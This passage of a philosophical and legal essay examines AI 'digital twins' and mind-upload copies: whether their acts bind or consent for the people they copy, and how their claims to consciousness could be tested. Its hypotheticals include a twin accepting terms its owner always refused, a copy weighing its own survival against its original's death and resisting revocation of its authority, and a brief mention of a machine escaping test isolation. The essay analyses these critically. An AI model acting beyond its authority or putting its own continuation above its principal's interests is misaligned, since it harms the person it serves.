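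A principal can also revoke her agent's authority whenever she likes. But ending actual authority doesn't immediately end apparent authority, because people who have dealt with the agent before may reasonably go on trusting him until they hear otherwise. If Maya retires her twin, she ought to tell her clients as well as the vendor.

None of this strictly applies to the twin, because under the Restatement an agent must be a person, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to keep refusing to treat AI agents as independent legal actors, since the agents can't pay damages or appear in court.

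In American statutes on electronic contracts, "electronic agents" are automated tools. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, protects such contracts as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents for the web, points out that the Act doesn't define what makes an action attributable. According to material from the Alaska Legislature, the uniform act removes obstacles to electronic dealing and leaves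 the ordinary rules of contract unchanged.

Treating the twin as a tool is simple. If you set a machine to send acceptances, you are responsible for them. But the twin, unlike a stamp, interprets its instructions and exercises discretion, which is the situation agency law developed to handle. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to analyse AI agents for this reason, but doubts that its usual remedies will work for them. It is hard to monitor a program that acts very fast for reasons nobody can inspect, and a threat to sue doesn't deter it.

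The twin's loyalty is also uncertain. A human agent who secretly took a commission from the other side would seriously breach their duty. Maya's twin may come from a vendor with its own partners, or from an employer who would prefer that she agree to the deadline. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about making a program follow its user's instructions, but much less about loyalty or the outsiders the program deals with.

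### Terms Maya would have refused

Suppose Maya takes private commissions in the evenings. A publisher offers her $4,000 for a book cover if it can also train an image generator on her entire portfolio. She has always refused such terms. While she is asleep, the twin replies, "Agreed, looking forward to it. Maya."

If her settings allowed the twin to accept any commission under $5,000, the contract very probably binds her, because she gave the twin broad permission, even though it used that permission badly. She could argue that permission to accept a fee for a cover didn't extend to licensing her life's work. But the publisher couldn't see her settings, and the acceptance looked like any other.

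Suppose Maya had allowed the twin only to draft messages, and a fault sent the message anyway. The twin would have had no actual authority. But if the publisher had signed three earlier contracts through the twin, and Maya had honoured them all without complaint, she would have given the publisher good reason to believe that the twin could accept work for her. Under ordinary principles of apparent authority, she would probably be bound again.

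The hardest case involves the same fault and a publisher Maya has never dealt with. Under agency law she should not be bound, because only the twin's own message suggested that it had authority. If the twin is merely a tool, the publisher has a better argument that she is bound, because she switched on a program that signs her name and a reasonable reader would take the message as hers. She would reply that a faulty machine isn't evidence of agreement. The electronic-transactions statutes don't settle the point. NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent*, a guide from a consumer-law organisation, notes that the party enforcing a contract must prove it exists, and that an electronic signature requires an intention to agree. A line at the foot of the email reading "Drafted by Maya's twin, not binding until she confirms" would probably decide the case in her favour.

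Other countries have different rules. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) binds someone who uses an electronic agent whether or not she reviewed what it did or the terms it accepted. However, a party dealing with an electronic agent is not bound if no person on that party's side could have reviewed the terms beforehand. So Maya might do better in Uganda if the publisher had also automated its side.

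If she reads the terms on Thursday and then spends the publisher's deposit, she has accepted the whole deal and can't keep the money while rejecting the clause. If she returns the deposit and objects at once, she hasn't ratified the deal. An unread summary in her inbox normally shouldn't count as approval either, because she doesn't yet know the terms.

A human agent who exceeded his authority would usually owe the publisher compensation, but the twin has no money. If the contract doesn't bind Maya, the publisher must absorb the loss or pursue the vendor. If it does, the loss falls on her, and she can try to recover it from the vendor, whose terms of service may well limit what it owes her.

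Even where the contract binds her, she hasn't consented to the clause in the sense that medical treatment requires. The law sometimes holds people to agreements they didn't want because someone else reasonably relied on those agreements. That is a fair way to divide losses between a designer and a publisher, but it wouldn't justify operating on someone.

### Decisions nobody else can make

Some acts don't count unless the person does them herself, however clearly she has authorised someone else. A witness can't send a friend to swear to what she saw. The Mental Capacity Act does not permit anyone to consent to marriage or sexual relations, or to vote in a public election, on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. An attorney can't ordinarily make a will for his principal. Many countries let a voter appoint a human proxy, and a few places allow marriage by proxy, but the voter or spouse has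 already made the choice and the proxy carries it out. A twin that picked the candidate or the husband would be making the choice for her.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm include the same idea in their test for when a "digital duplicate" of a real person is permissible. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) lists the test's five conditions. There must be informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continuing use, at least some positive value in having it, openness with those who deal with it, and suitable steps to reduce harm, and the situation must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a busy man who leaves his duplicate to chat with his wife in the evening. A better duplicate would not help, because she wanted him to listen.

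Maya's twin easily meets some of these conditions, since she bought it and it is useful. It fails on openness as soon as a client mistakes its messages for hers, and it shouldn't be the one to tell a junior designer that he is losing his job. Danaher and Nyholm offer the conditions as jointly sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs some other defence.

### Consenting to be copied

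Danaher and Nyholm's first condition, informed consent, is also the most disputed. They think consent is informed if the person knows who is copying her and for what purpose. She should be able to try out the duplicate and veto it before anyone else meets it. She can withdraw at any time, and new uses need fresh consent. Kozlovski and Makhortykh, who apply the test to Holocaust testimony, ask whether this is achievable. They question what she would have to be told, whether she can take her consent back, and whether being duplicated, like slavery, might be something nobody can truly consent to.

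Maya seems able to give informed consent to a twin with narrow powers. She can't foresee every email it will write, but neither can someone who hires an assistant. She needs to understand the limits of the twin's authority and the ways it tends to go wrong. Informed consent to the model itself is harder because, as Park and colleagues warned their participants, later models may infer more about a person.

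Consent to slavery is void largely because it gives up the power to refuse anything later. Maya keeps that power as long as she can switch off the twin. A contract that let her employer keep running the twin after she resigned would be closer to slavery, but the word would still be too strong because she could work and speak for herself. Her former colleagues, though, would get what appeared to be her opinions from a program she could no longer correct.

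Everything therefore depends on whether she can actually withdraw. To revoke the twin's authority, she only has to message the vendor and her clients. Getting rid of the twin is much harder, because files are easy to copy and she may never learn how many copies exist. Danaher and Nyholm admit that loss of control makes reducing harm probably the hardest of their conditions to meet. A commentary from Tech Policy Press argues that their conditions need to be backed by enforceable legal rights. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, published in July 2026 with Nyholm and Kozlovski among its 23 co-authors, proposes judging duplicates by harm and proportionality, and giving permission, openness and authenticity different weight in fields such as medicine and entertainment. That seems right for deciding how much paperwork a tutoring program needs. It helps Maya less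 if the publisher has already trained its image generator on her drawings, because withdrawing her consent won't remove them.

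## The exact copy asked to decide for its original

The Pelkey avatar, the questionnaire twins and Maya's assistant were all poor copies, so their mistakes could always explain the trouble. To rule out that explanation, suppose Ann's copy was perfect when the hospital started it on Monday. It had all her memories, including those she had never told anyone, and it would have answered any question that morning as she would, for the same reasons. On Friday she is unconscious. Her doctors explain the operation to the copy, it understands them, nobody pressures it, and it says yes. A patient who agreed to her own operation in this way would have given valid consent.

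### Why likeness doesn't seem to be enough

The argument that this isn't Ann's consent has three premises:

1. Consent waives a right. Surgery wrongs Ann unless she gives up her claim not to be cut open.
2. Only the person who holds a right, or someone she has empowered, can waive it.
3. While Ann is alive, the copy is a second individual.

If all three are true, being exactly like Ann doesn't enable the copy to waive her right, whether or not the copy is conscious.

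Accuracy can't replace Ann's permission, just as a P4's prediction can't replace S's permission. A surgeon who knew for certain that Ann would agree would still wrong her by slipping an anaesthetic into her drip without asking.

Relatives and courts decide for unconscious patients every day, but the bioethicist Anthony Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, doubts that they are consenting. He regards what relatives provide as advice, even though they may be the best source of information about what a patient wanted. He also questions whether anyone the patient didn't authorise gives genuine consent, or just a practical or legal solution when somebody has to decide. That seems right. If a judge approves Ann's operation, the surgeon may go ahead, but nobody would say that Ann had agreed to it. These cases therefore don't seem to refute the claim that only the holder of a right or her appointee can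 waive it. Parliament could give exact copies a power like the judge's, but that power would come from the statute, and Parliament could just as easily give it to Ann's sister.

That leaves the claim that the copy is a second individual. The case for it is easiest to see on Thursday, when Ann is awake and competent. If the copy's "yes" were her consent, her doctors could get it from the computer without asking her, and if she then said no, the same person would have agreed and refused at once. On Thursday it seems obvious that Ann and the copy are two parties and that the operation is Ann's to refuse. It would be strange if the copy became Ann on Friday because she had lost consciousness.

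Goldwater sets out an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses a similar idea. A machine scans Dave and creates DigiDave, while the biological Dave carries on as before. The natural conclusion is that DigiDave is someone else. Killing the biological Dave afterwards couldn't turn DigiDave into Dave, because who DigiDave is shouldn't depend on what happens to another body. By the same reasoning, Ann's fainting can't turn her copy into Ann.

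### The Branch-Line Case

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who often travels to Mars by a machine that records the state of all his cells, destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars from new matter. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the new scanner doesn't destroy the traveller's body, but it has damaged his heart and he will die within days. He talks to his replica by intercom, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book.

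Parfit called this the Branch-Line Case and accepted that it involves two people. The replica does not feel it when the man on Earth pinches himself, and it will not feel his heart attack.

Parfit disputed how much this matters. He thought that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections. So when the machine works normally and destroys the traveller, there is no further fact about whether the replica is him. "He arrived on Mars" and "he died and someone just like him appeared" describe the same events. The rational thing to care about is the psychological connection, which Parfit called relation R. Parfit (1993) argued that one person can't be identical with two different people, but what matters in survival need not be one-to-one. He concluded that the man on the Branch Line has a prospect about as good as ordinary survival, though Parfit (1987)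 admitted that he would find this hard to believe.

Ann could take comfort from this view, because if she dies in surgery, someone will still remember her childhood and care about her friends. But it gives the copy no power over her treatment. A father may care about his daughter's future as much as his own, but he still can't sign her consent form once she is an adult. *Reasons and Persons* also accepts that when original and replica coexist, it makes a real difference which of them feels a pain.

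*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that relation R also holds across the branches, between the man on Earth and the replica on Mars. If so, it also holds between Ann and her copy on Thursday, when she is reading her newspaper and the copy has no say, so it can't be what gives the copy a say on Friday.

### Other accounts of who the copy is

Some theories give the copy a better claim to be Ann than Parfit's does, and others give it none. The copy's claim depends largely on whether Ann survives the scan.

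| View | What it takes to be Ann | The copy, if Ann survives the scan | The copy, if the scan destroys her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Being the same living organism | Someone else | Someone else |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Having a mind that continues hers, with no rival | Not Ann | Ann, if a scan can continue a mind |
| Shared past | Having had her life so far | A second person, who shared Ann's life until Monday | Ann, if a scan can continue a mind |
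| Branching identity | Having a mind that descends from hers, however many others do | As much her successor as the patient is | Ann |
| Abstract pattern | Being an instance of the same pattern | A second instance of Ann, until they differ | An instance of Ann |

Animalism, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, is the simplest of these views. It holds that each of us is a biological organism. A program isn't an organism, so on this view an upload isn't you. Olson also describes the opposing argument, that the upload's mental properties would resemble yours and be caused by them, just as your mental properties today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. If that is all it takes to continue existing, the upload is you.

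This reasoning runs into trouble when the original survives, because the patient's mind also continues Sunday's Ann, and two people can't both be her. Defenders of psychological continuity usually add that it must not branch. Taken literally, this rule means that if a scan can continue a mind, Ann's mind has branched, neither successor is Ann, and a painless scan has ended her existence without her noticing. One way to avoid this result is to require the continuity to run through a living brain in the normal way. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that identity goes to the closest continuer, presumably the patient, since she has Ann's body as well as her mind. On all these versions, the copy isn't Ann while the patient is alive.

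The philosopher David Lewis (1983) counted the people differently in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*. He held that a person is made up of short-lived stages, as a road is made up of stretches, and that two people can share stages just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, if Ann's mind divides on Monday, two people had been sharing her life from the start. The copy learned to walk when she did, and it also signed anything she signed on Sunday. No other account gives the copy a better claim to Ann's past. But there are still two people on Friday, and the surgeon will operate on only one of them.

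Keith Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that people who call the upload "just a copy" assume what they need to prove when they describe the scan as leaving "you" behind in your body. He compares the scan to cell division, in which one cell becomes two and neither is the original. On this view, called branching identity and also defended by Michael Cerullo, the patient and the upload descend equally from Ann as she was on Sunday.

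Equal descent doesn't give the patient or the upload authority over the other. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, published by Practical Ethics, compares uploading to an early embryo splitting into identical twins. Both twins come from the same embryo, but neither can consent to the other's surgery. The branching view also treats the patient and the upload alike, so if the upload could consent to an operation on the patient, the patient could consent to technicians rewriting the upload, which an upload with Ann's temper would object to.

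Chalmers noticed that treating DigiDave and the biological Dave both as successors raises uncomfortable questions about whether they have the same rights. Perhaps they do, but only as two citizens have the same right to refuse surgery, each for his own body.

Branching is easier to accept for questions about the past. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* distinguishes a type from its instances to allow for branching in legal and moral responsibility. If Ann had stolen money in 2019, it might be reasonable to hold both successors responsible, since each continues the person who took it. Consent on Friday, however, is a new act that only one of them performs.

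The strongest case that the copy is Ann while she is alive comes from Goldwater's condition that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel. Goldwater doesn't claim that minds are abstract objects. But if they are, the patient and the program on Monday are both genuine instances of the same Ann, just as two paperbacks are instances of the same novel.

But surgeons operate on particular bodies. If you tear a page out of your copy of a book, mine is undamaged, and a right not to be cut open makes little sense unless it belongs to the instance that has the body. The instances also stop matching almost at once, since one hears a nurse and the other a technician. Wiley, who also thinks of identity as an abstract pattern, accepts that instances that come to differ in this way no longer share an identity.

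Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, emphasise the social construction of identity. If Ann's family, bank and hospital all treated the copy as Ann, it might become Ann for their purposes, and this could give it real authority. But that authority would depend on their recognising the copy, and they could reject an exact copy or accept a bad one.

### If the scan destroys the original

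The copy has a much better claim to be Ann if the scan destroys her brain, as present methods would, because no patient is left with a rival claim. Chalmers has an argument that she would survive. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work the same way. Each month he still seems to be Dave, so after 100 months Dave has a silicon brain. If the doctors speed this up until they replace everything at once, Chalmers says the result is the same as destroying the brain and uploading it.

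Goldwater objects that replacing a thing's parts isn't a way of uploading it, just as patching a sheet of paper until none of the old paper remains isn't a way of faxing it. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, defend the link between gradual replacement and scan-and-copy. They point out that both could in principle produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and they see no good reason why the procedure used should determine whose brain it is.

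Whoever is right, the answer doesn't help Ann's doctors. If the scan has destroyed her brain, there is no unconscious patient and no operation to approve. Either the upload is Ann and can make decisions about its own repairs and house, but isn't speaking for anybody else, or it isn't Ann and she is dead. Gradual replacement doesn't help either, because there is only one person to ask throughout. On most theories, then, the copy is Ann only when there is no separate Ann for it to speak for.

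### Who takes the risk

Even if all of this is wrong and the copy is Ann in some sense while the patient lives, it still won't be the one on the operating table.

Say that without the operation Ann will live but be partly paralysed, and that she values that life at 0.8 of a healthy one. The operation has a 70% chance of curing her completely and a 30% chance of killing her. If death counts as 0, the operation is worth 0.7, so by her own values she should refuse. Now suppose the copy has been persuaded by some of what Parfit says. It thinks Ann's death would be only half as bad as usual, because the copy will carry on, so it counts that outcome as 0.5. The operation is then worth

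0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85

and the copy says yes. Any value above a third would lead to the same answer.

The copy calculated correctly and might even be right about what matters, but Ann is entitled to decide for herself whether having a copy makes death more acceptable. The copy answers that question knowing that it will be alive on Saturday either way. It may also gain from her death, because it could take her place in her family, while the hospital might switch it off if she recovers. Ann may be honest, but she has never had to be honest under this temptation.

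Surrogates, like the copy, don't bear the risk of what they approve. If Ann's sister approves the operation, Ann is the one who undergoes it. This is a good reason to give surrogates less freedom than patients, as English law does with its best-interests rule. The copy can't reasonably claim a patient's freedom to choose unwisely when the patient will suffer the consequences.

### What the copy learned on Wednesday

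The copy was exact on Monday, but by Friday it no longer is. Parfit (1973) distinguished between psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering a particular day, and continuity, which needs only a chain of such links. You may remember nothing of a day when you were six and still be continuous with that child through the days between. On Monday morning the patient and the copy are equally well connected to Ann as she was on Sunday. After that, neither remembers anything that happens to the other.

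Suppose that on Monday Ann opposes the operation because she has heard that it leaves 20% of patients unable to speak. The copy starts with the same opinion. On Wednesday it reads a new study in which the figure is only 2%, and it changes its mind. Ann doesn't see the study. On Thursday she tells a nurse that she has got used to the idea of a wheelchair and that her daughter has just announced a wedding for next month. Recovery from the operation would take four months. On Friday Ann is unconscious, and the copy consents to the operation.

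That is not what Ann last said she wanted. The copy's change of mind is good evidence that Ann, as she was on Monday, would have reacted to the study the same way. But the copy doesn't know about the wedding. Ann might have read the study, been relieved, and still put the operation off until after the summer.

To ask the copy honestly about the operation, the doctors have to tell it that it is a program and that the body belongs to somebody else. This can change its answer, as it did when the copy took comfort from its own survival. If they instead let it think that it is Ann, waking up on Friday, its consent would not be informed, because it would not know who would have the operation.

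Even an exact copy can lose its advantage quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ann's answer has changed since Monday and a 20% chance that the copy's has, and that these changes are independent. For a yes-or-no question, they agree on Friday if neither has changed or both have:

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

With these invented numbers, the copy matches Ann 74% of the time, not much better than the 68% for surrogates in the studies Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed. The doctors could improve the odds of a match by telling the copy everything Ann heard that week, since both would tend to react similarly to the same news. They could also start a new copy from Monday's scan, and that copy wouldn't have read the study. But it wouldn't know anything about Ann's week either, and the hospital could keep restarting copies until one gave the answer the hospital wanted.

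The copy does nothing wrong by changing its mind. Ann has done so all her life without losing the right to decide. But if the copy changes its mind about an operation, its new view doesn't replace Ann's, as a new view of her own would.

### What Ann signed on Sunday

The best reply to the argument is that Ann could have authorized the copy in advance. Suppose that on Sunday she signs a document that says, "If I cannot decide about my treatment, the emulation made from tomorrow's scan is to decide for me." The copy then doesn't have to be Ann to decide for her, because she has authorized it to.

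Wrigley explains the moral basis for such appointments as precedent autonomy, the right to decide now for a time when you will no longer be able to. On this view, an appointed proxy's decision is an extension of the patient's own decision-making. He also explains that people might prefer a proxy to written instructions because very specific instructions rarely fit what happens, vague ones are hard to apply, and neither kind changes when there is news. An exact copy could respond to Friday's news and would remember what Ann meant by every word she wrote on Sunday.

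This reply works, at least morally. English law would probably not recognise the appointment, but if some legal system did, the copy could permit the operation as Ann's delegate. A solicitor named in the same document would have the same power, and the copy's likeness to Ann only explains why she preferred it to the solicitor.

Ann would have to think hard about the document's scope. She knows the copy's character, because it is hers, but she has never found out how she would behave if she discovered that she was a program. She ought to say whether the copy may treat its own survival as a consolation for her death, and whether it may act on information she never had. Its "yes" after reading the study is within its authority if she told it to use its judgment, but not if she told it to follow her last stated wishes, because then it should have found out what she said on Thursday.

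The authority should probably also expire. Ann chose the copy because it matched her, and the match gets worse every day. Change matters less in a friend who acts as proxy, because people don't choose a friend for being identical to them. A limit of thirty days would be crude but workable. If the authority ended as soon as the copy learned something Ann didn't know, the copy would be useless, because the doctors have to tell it what happened on Friday. It would be better for Ann to talk to the copy regularly while she can and renew the appointment if she is still happy with it. If she had done this on Thursday morning, she would have heard about the study and could have made the decision herself.

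Suppose instead that Ann tells her doctors on Thursday that she no longer wants the copy involved. The copy objects that it signed the document too. It remembers holding the pen, and it hasn't changed its mind.

The copy's memory of signing doesn't prove that it signed. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a traveller thinks "Snow is falling" just before he presses the button that creates his replica on Mars. The replica wakes, seems to remember that thought, and thinks "So it must be cold". It believes that it had both thoughts, but it had only the second. Similarly, if the copy began to exist on Monday, after the signing, it vividly remembers signing something that it never signed.

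On Lewis's view, the copy signed the document too, because it shared Ann's life on Sunday. But he also held that a thought they shared couldn't be about only one of them. So when Sunday's Ann wrote "decide for me", "me" didn't refer to a single person. The document would have to mean something like "whichever of us is in the computer is to decide for whichever of us is in the bed."

Even then, only the patient should be able to revoke Ann's document. Suppose two sisters who own a flat together appoint an agent to let it, and one later sells her share to the other. Both remember signing the agent's contract, but only the sister who still owns the flat can dismiss him. Similarly, Ann's document gave the copy power over a body, and since Monday only the patient has had that body. The copy can resign, as any delegate can, but it can't keep its role if the patient revokes the document.

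Ann might have tried to rule this out in advance. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist will one day inherit a large estate. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's agreement, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. She is to regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". Years later he asks, and tells her he releases her from the promise. She thinks he can't, because the man she promised no longer exists. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) raises the question of whether a promise like hers attaches to a person or to a self.

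Suppose that on Sunday Ann told her doctors to ignore her if she got frightened and tried to dismiss the copy. The Russian's younger self couldn't come back to hold his wife to her promise, but Ann's copy can argue with the doctors. It can tell them that it still wants what Ann wanted on Sunday, and that the woman in the bed is the one who has changed. The doctors might find this hard to answer, but Ann is competent on Thursday, and competent patients can normally change their minds about treatment, even if they once asked their doctors not to let them. The Russian's wife was protecting land meant for other people, whereas the doctors would be overriding Ann for the sake of her own earlier wishes.

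### Asking the copy what it knows

If Ann signed nothing, or revoked what she signed, the copy can't permit the operation. Her doctors should still talk to it, because it is probably the best witness they have. Her sister may know that Ann was afraid of losing her speech, but the copy also knows that the fear dated from her father's stroke, and whether she would have risked her speech for a good enough chance of walking again.

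Doctors should ask the copy different questions from the ones they ask a patient, because it is a witness. "Do you want the operation?" invites its own opinion. It would be more useful to ask what it thought when it woke up on Monday, what has changed its mind since, and whether Ann had heard the same news. The doctors should also ask how much its answer depends on the fact that it will survive whatever happens to her. They can then tell it about the wedding and ask again.

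The nurse is also a witness, and she is a better witness to Thursday's conversation than the copy is. Whoever has the authority to decide can combine the two accounts and may well conclude that Ann would have wanted to wait, if waiting is medically possible.

The doctors can easily check some of what the copy tells them. If it says the study found a 2% risk, they can look up the study. But if it says Ann had secretly been willing to take the risk, nobody else can confirm that until she wakes up.

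## The uploaded mind's word about itself, and how to check it

Suppose Ann's doctors ask the copy why they should rely on what it tells them, and it answers, "I am conscious, I am still her, and this is what I want." Each part of that answer needs its own evidence, because the copy could know exactly what Ann wants without having any experiences, or it could be conscious and still be wrong about her.

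### "I am conscious"

A conscious being has experiences, such as the taste of coffee or dread before an operation, while a coffee machine presumably has none. Philosophers use the word *zombie* for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences, and they disagree about whether one could exist.

An accurate emulation reproduces the brain activity that leads Ann to talk about her experiences, so it will say that it is conscious even if it is a zombie. As with "I'm Ann", this statement has a Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, of about 1. A doctor who gave the copy a 60% chance of being conscious should still give it 60% after a long and moving conversation.

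A doctor who started at 95% should stay there too, so this is no reason to think the copy is a zombie. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If they are right, an accurate copy of Ann is conscious, but the doctors could have worked that out from its design before anyone connected the loudspeaker. Its words are mainly evidence that the program runs properly, because a faulty emulation would be more likely to babble or fall silent.

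Ann's sister could not prove that she is conscious by saying so either. We believe her because she has the same kind of brain we do, but it is unclear whether an upload is similar to us in the way that matters for consciousness.

The philosopher David Chalmers tries to settle this in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with an argument that doesn't rely on the upload's word. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace Ann's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to incoming signals just as the old neuron did. Her behaviour never changes, and she ends up with a silicon brain. If that brain has no experiences, Ann must have lost hers at some point during the replacement.

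If her experiences had vanished at once, replacing a single neuron out of roughly 86 billion would have ended them all. If they had faded instead, then halfway through the replacement she would look at a ripe tomato and say it is bright red while experiencing a faint pink. She would be alert and reasonable, but wrong about almost everything she was experiencing and unable to notice. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks her experiences would most likely stay as they were.

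In another version, he has surgeons install a silicon duplicate beside part of Ann's visual system and switch between the two. If the two systems produced different experiences, Ann could see the tomato turn from red to blue and back, and she would keep talking as though nothing had happened.

I find this a good reason to raise the 60%, though it isn't a proof, and Chalmers accepts that fading experiences are logically possible. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology can reply that we should expect Ann to stay silent even if her experience faded, because the chips are designed to behave as her neurons did, and she could mention a change only if some of them behaved differently. The argument is also about chips wired together like a brain. An upload might instead be a program on an ordinary computer, which works through the equations for one group of neurons after another, and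 we would need a further step to conclude that the program would have the same experiences.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks we have no reason to expect consciousness in an emulation until we encounter a mind in something other than a living body. He calls this an empirical question, to be settled by building an accurate emulation and seeing what happens. But the emulation would say it was conscious even if it were a zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experience, so its word would not settle the question.

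He also suggests that an upload's experiences might differ from the original's, much as two works of art can look exactly alike but mean different things. He cites a Jorge Luis Borges story about a modern writer who produces passages identical to *Don Quixote*. The comparison is rather loose. The two texts differ in meaning because of who wrote them and when, and it isn't obvious how that kind of difference would change an experience such as the taste of coffee.

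Given this uncertainty, the philosopher Nicholas Agar advises against uploading. His argument in *Humanity's End* (2010) is a wager modelled on Pascal's argument for believing in God and named after John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle is wrong, someone who uploads may gain a longer or better life. If he is right and the scan destroys her brain, she dies and leaves behind a talking machine. Agar thinks even a modest chance of this is reason enough not to upload, especially because he expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will offer long and healthy lives to people who keep their bodies. The argument is persuasive for a healthy woman of thirty, but less so for someone with a week to live.

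Testimonials from uploads would be little evidence that the procedure had worked, even if a clinic published a thousand of them, because the uploads would all say it had worked whether or not it had.

### Schneider's tests

The philosopher Susan Schneider has looked for tests that could overcome this problem. She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner developed one, the AI Consciousness Test. They wanted to question a machine that could not have learned to talk about consciousness from people.

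*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes testing a highly capable AI that has no body and communicates only through a chat terminal. Its makers keep it off the internet and prevent it from learning much about minds or brains. An examiner asks it about ideas that conscious people grasp easily, such as life after death or two people swapping bodies, and might ask whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. A machine without experiences should be able to discuss a film in which two people swap jobs, but should struggle with one in which they swap bodies. If so, a conscious machine would be more likely to answer fluently than one without experiences, and the likelihood ratio would rise above 1.

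In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, Schneider and Turner say that the machine's isolation only has to last long enough for the test, in answer to the worry that a clever machine might escape. Deciding what the machine may learn beforehand is harder. It can't answer a question about surviving deletion unless it knows what "survive" means, but a very capable machine might work out from a few such words what the examiner hopes to hear.

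In *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, Udell and Schwitzgebel welcome the attempt to devise a test. Their main objection is that probably few researchers have just the kind of worry it would relieve. People who readily accept that machines can be conscious don't need the test. Those who doubt it usually worry that a machine with the wrong internal structure could convincingly act as if it were conscious, and they can explain a pass in the same way.

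The test is no use for Ann's copy anyway, because the copy has her memories, including those of films about body-swapping and conversations about death. Its makers can't keep it ignorant of consciousness without removing much of what they copied from her.

The subject of Schneider's Chip Test would be Ann herself. Doctors would temporarily suppress activity in one region of her brain, let a silicon chip take over its work, and ask her whether the relevant experience was still there. If she said she still saw the tomato as vividly as before, they would conclude that the chip could support conscious vision.

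A properly working chip sends the rest of Ann's brain the same signals as the tissue it replaced, including the parts that produce her report. She will therefore say "still vivid" even if the experience has gone. If she says that everything went dark, the chip must have sent different signals, which means it is faulty. Either way, the doctors learn about the chip's function. Chalmers, whose switch case has the same structure, thinks it very unlikely that Ann could be so wrong about her own experience, and anyone who agrees with him can predict the result without the operation.

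Schneider's chapter *How to Catch an AI Zombie* adds a test that doesn't depend on what the machine says. The test draws on integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and others developed. Roughly, the theory measures how far the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, and identifies consciousness with a high degree of this integration. Supporters of the theory generally hold that an ordinary computer would score very low even while running a perfect emulation of a brain. A measurement could confirm the low score, but it would show that Ann's copy lacked experiences only if the theory was true.

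### "I am still her"

Under most theories of personal identity, whether the copy is Ann depends on facts such as whether her body is alive or her mind has branched. The copy's conviction that it is Ann doesn't help settle the question, and it got that conviction from the scan.

Hauskeller considers the comparison of minds to novels, which Goldwater also uses, and points out that a novel needs a reader. If you and I read the same page at the same speed, completely absorbed, our thoughts might be identical for a minute, but we would still be two people. He thinks a self relates to a mind roughly as a reader relates to a book, so the contents of Ann's mind could be in the computer with somebody else "reading" them.

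Hauskeller also rejects the inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of Chalmers's argument about Dave, in which someone who survives each small replacement must also survive the final step to an electronic brain. Hauskeller replies that water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid at each step until it freezes, so a long series of harmless changes doesn't guarantee that the next one is harmless. Like Goldwater, he thinks that copying a brain is different in kind from replacing its parts.

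The reply about water works against Kurzweil, but if the self is a reader that can change while every thought and memory stays the same, Ann can't be sure she is the same self who went to bed last night. No test could settle the question for her or for her copy.

### The mind that nobody could hear

*Where Am I?*, a story that the philosopher Dennett presented as a lecture, describes what can go wrong when two minds share a voice. Scientists remove Dennett's brain, which he calls Yorick, and keep it alive in a vat in Houston while it controls his body by radio. They also build Hubert, a computer duplicate of the brain. Both receive the same signals from his body, and for weeks the technicians record identical outputs from the two. Dennett calls this very encouraging, but not proof that they have copied the brain's functional structure.

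After an accident he gets a new body and a master switch that puts either Yorick or Hubert in control of it. He can flip the switch mid-sentence and finish without a pause. He carries the switch at his waist, with its two positions unmarked, and tries it every few months. At the end of the lecture he flips it in front of his audience, and the voice changes completely: "THANK GOD! I THOUGHT YOU’D NEVER FLIP THAT SWITCH!"

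Two weeks earlier, the brain and the computer had fallen slightly out of sync, so each responded a little differently to what happened next, and the difference grew. One mind kept running the body. The other still felt everything but couldn't control the body, and it heard its own voice say things it hadn't meant to say. Nobody around them noticed anything odd.

If Dennett had signed a consent form during those two weeks, his signature would have looked normal, and the other mind would have watched the hand write it. The two minds' behaviour had matched in the past, but this was no protection, because once the technicians stopped comparing the outputs, nobody could hear the mind that disagreed.

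A hospital could create the same situation by accident. It might run Ann's copy on two computers in case one fails, connect only one to the loudspeaker, and discard the other's output. If the two runs disagreed about the operation, her doctors would hear only one confident answer. In this case, the hospital could easily fix the problem by keeping both records and comparing them.

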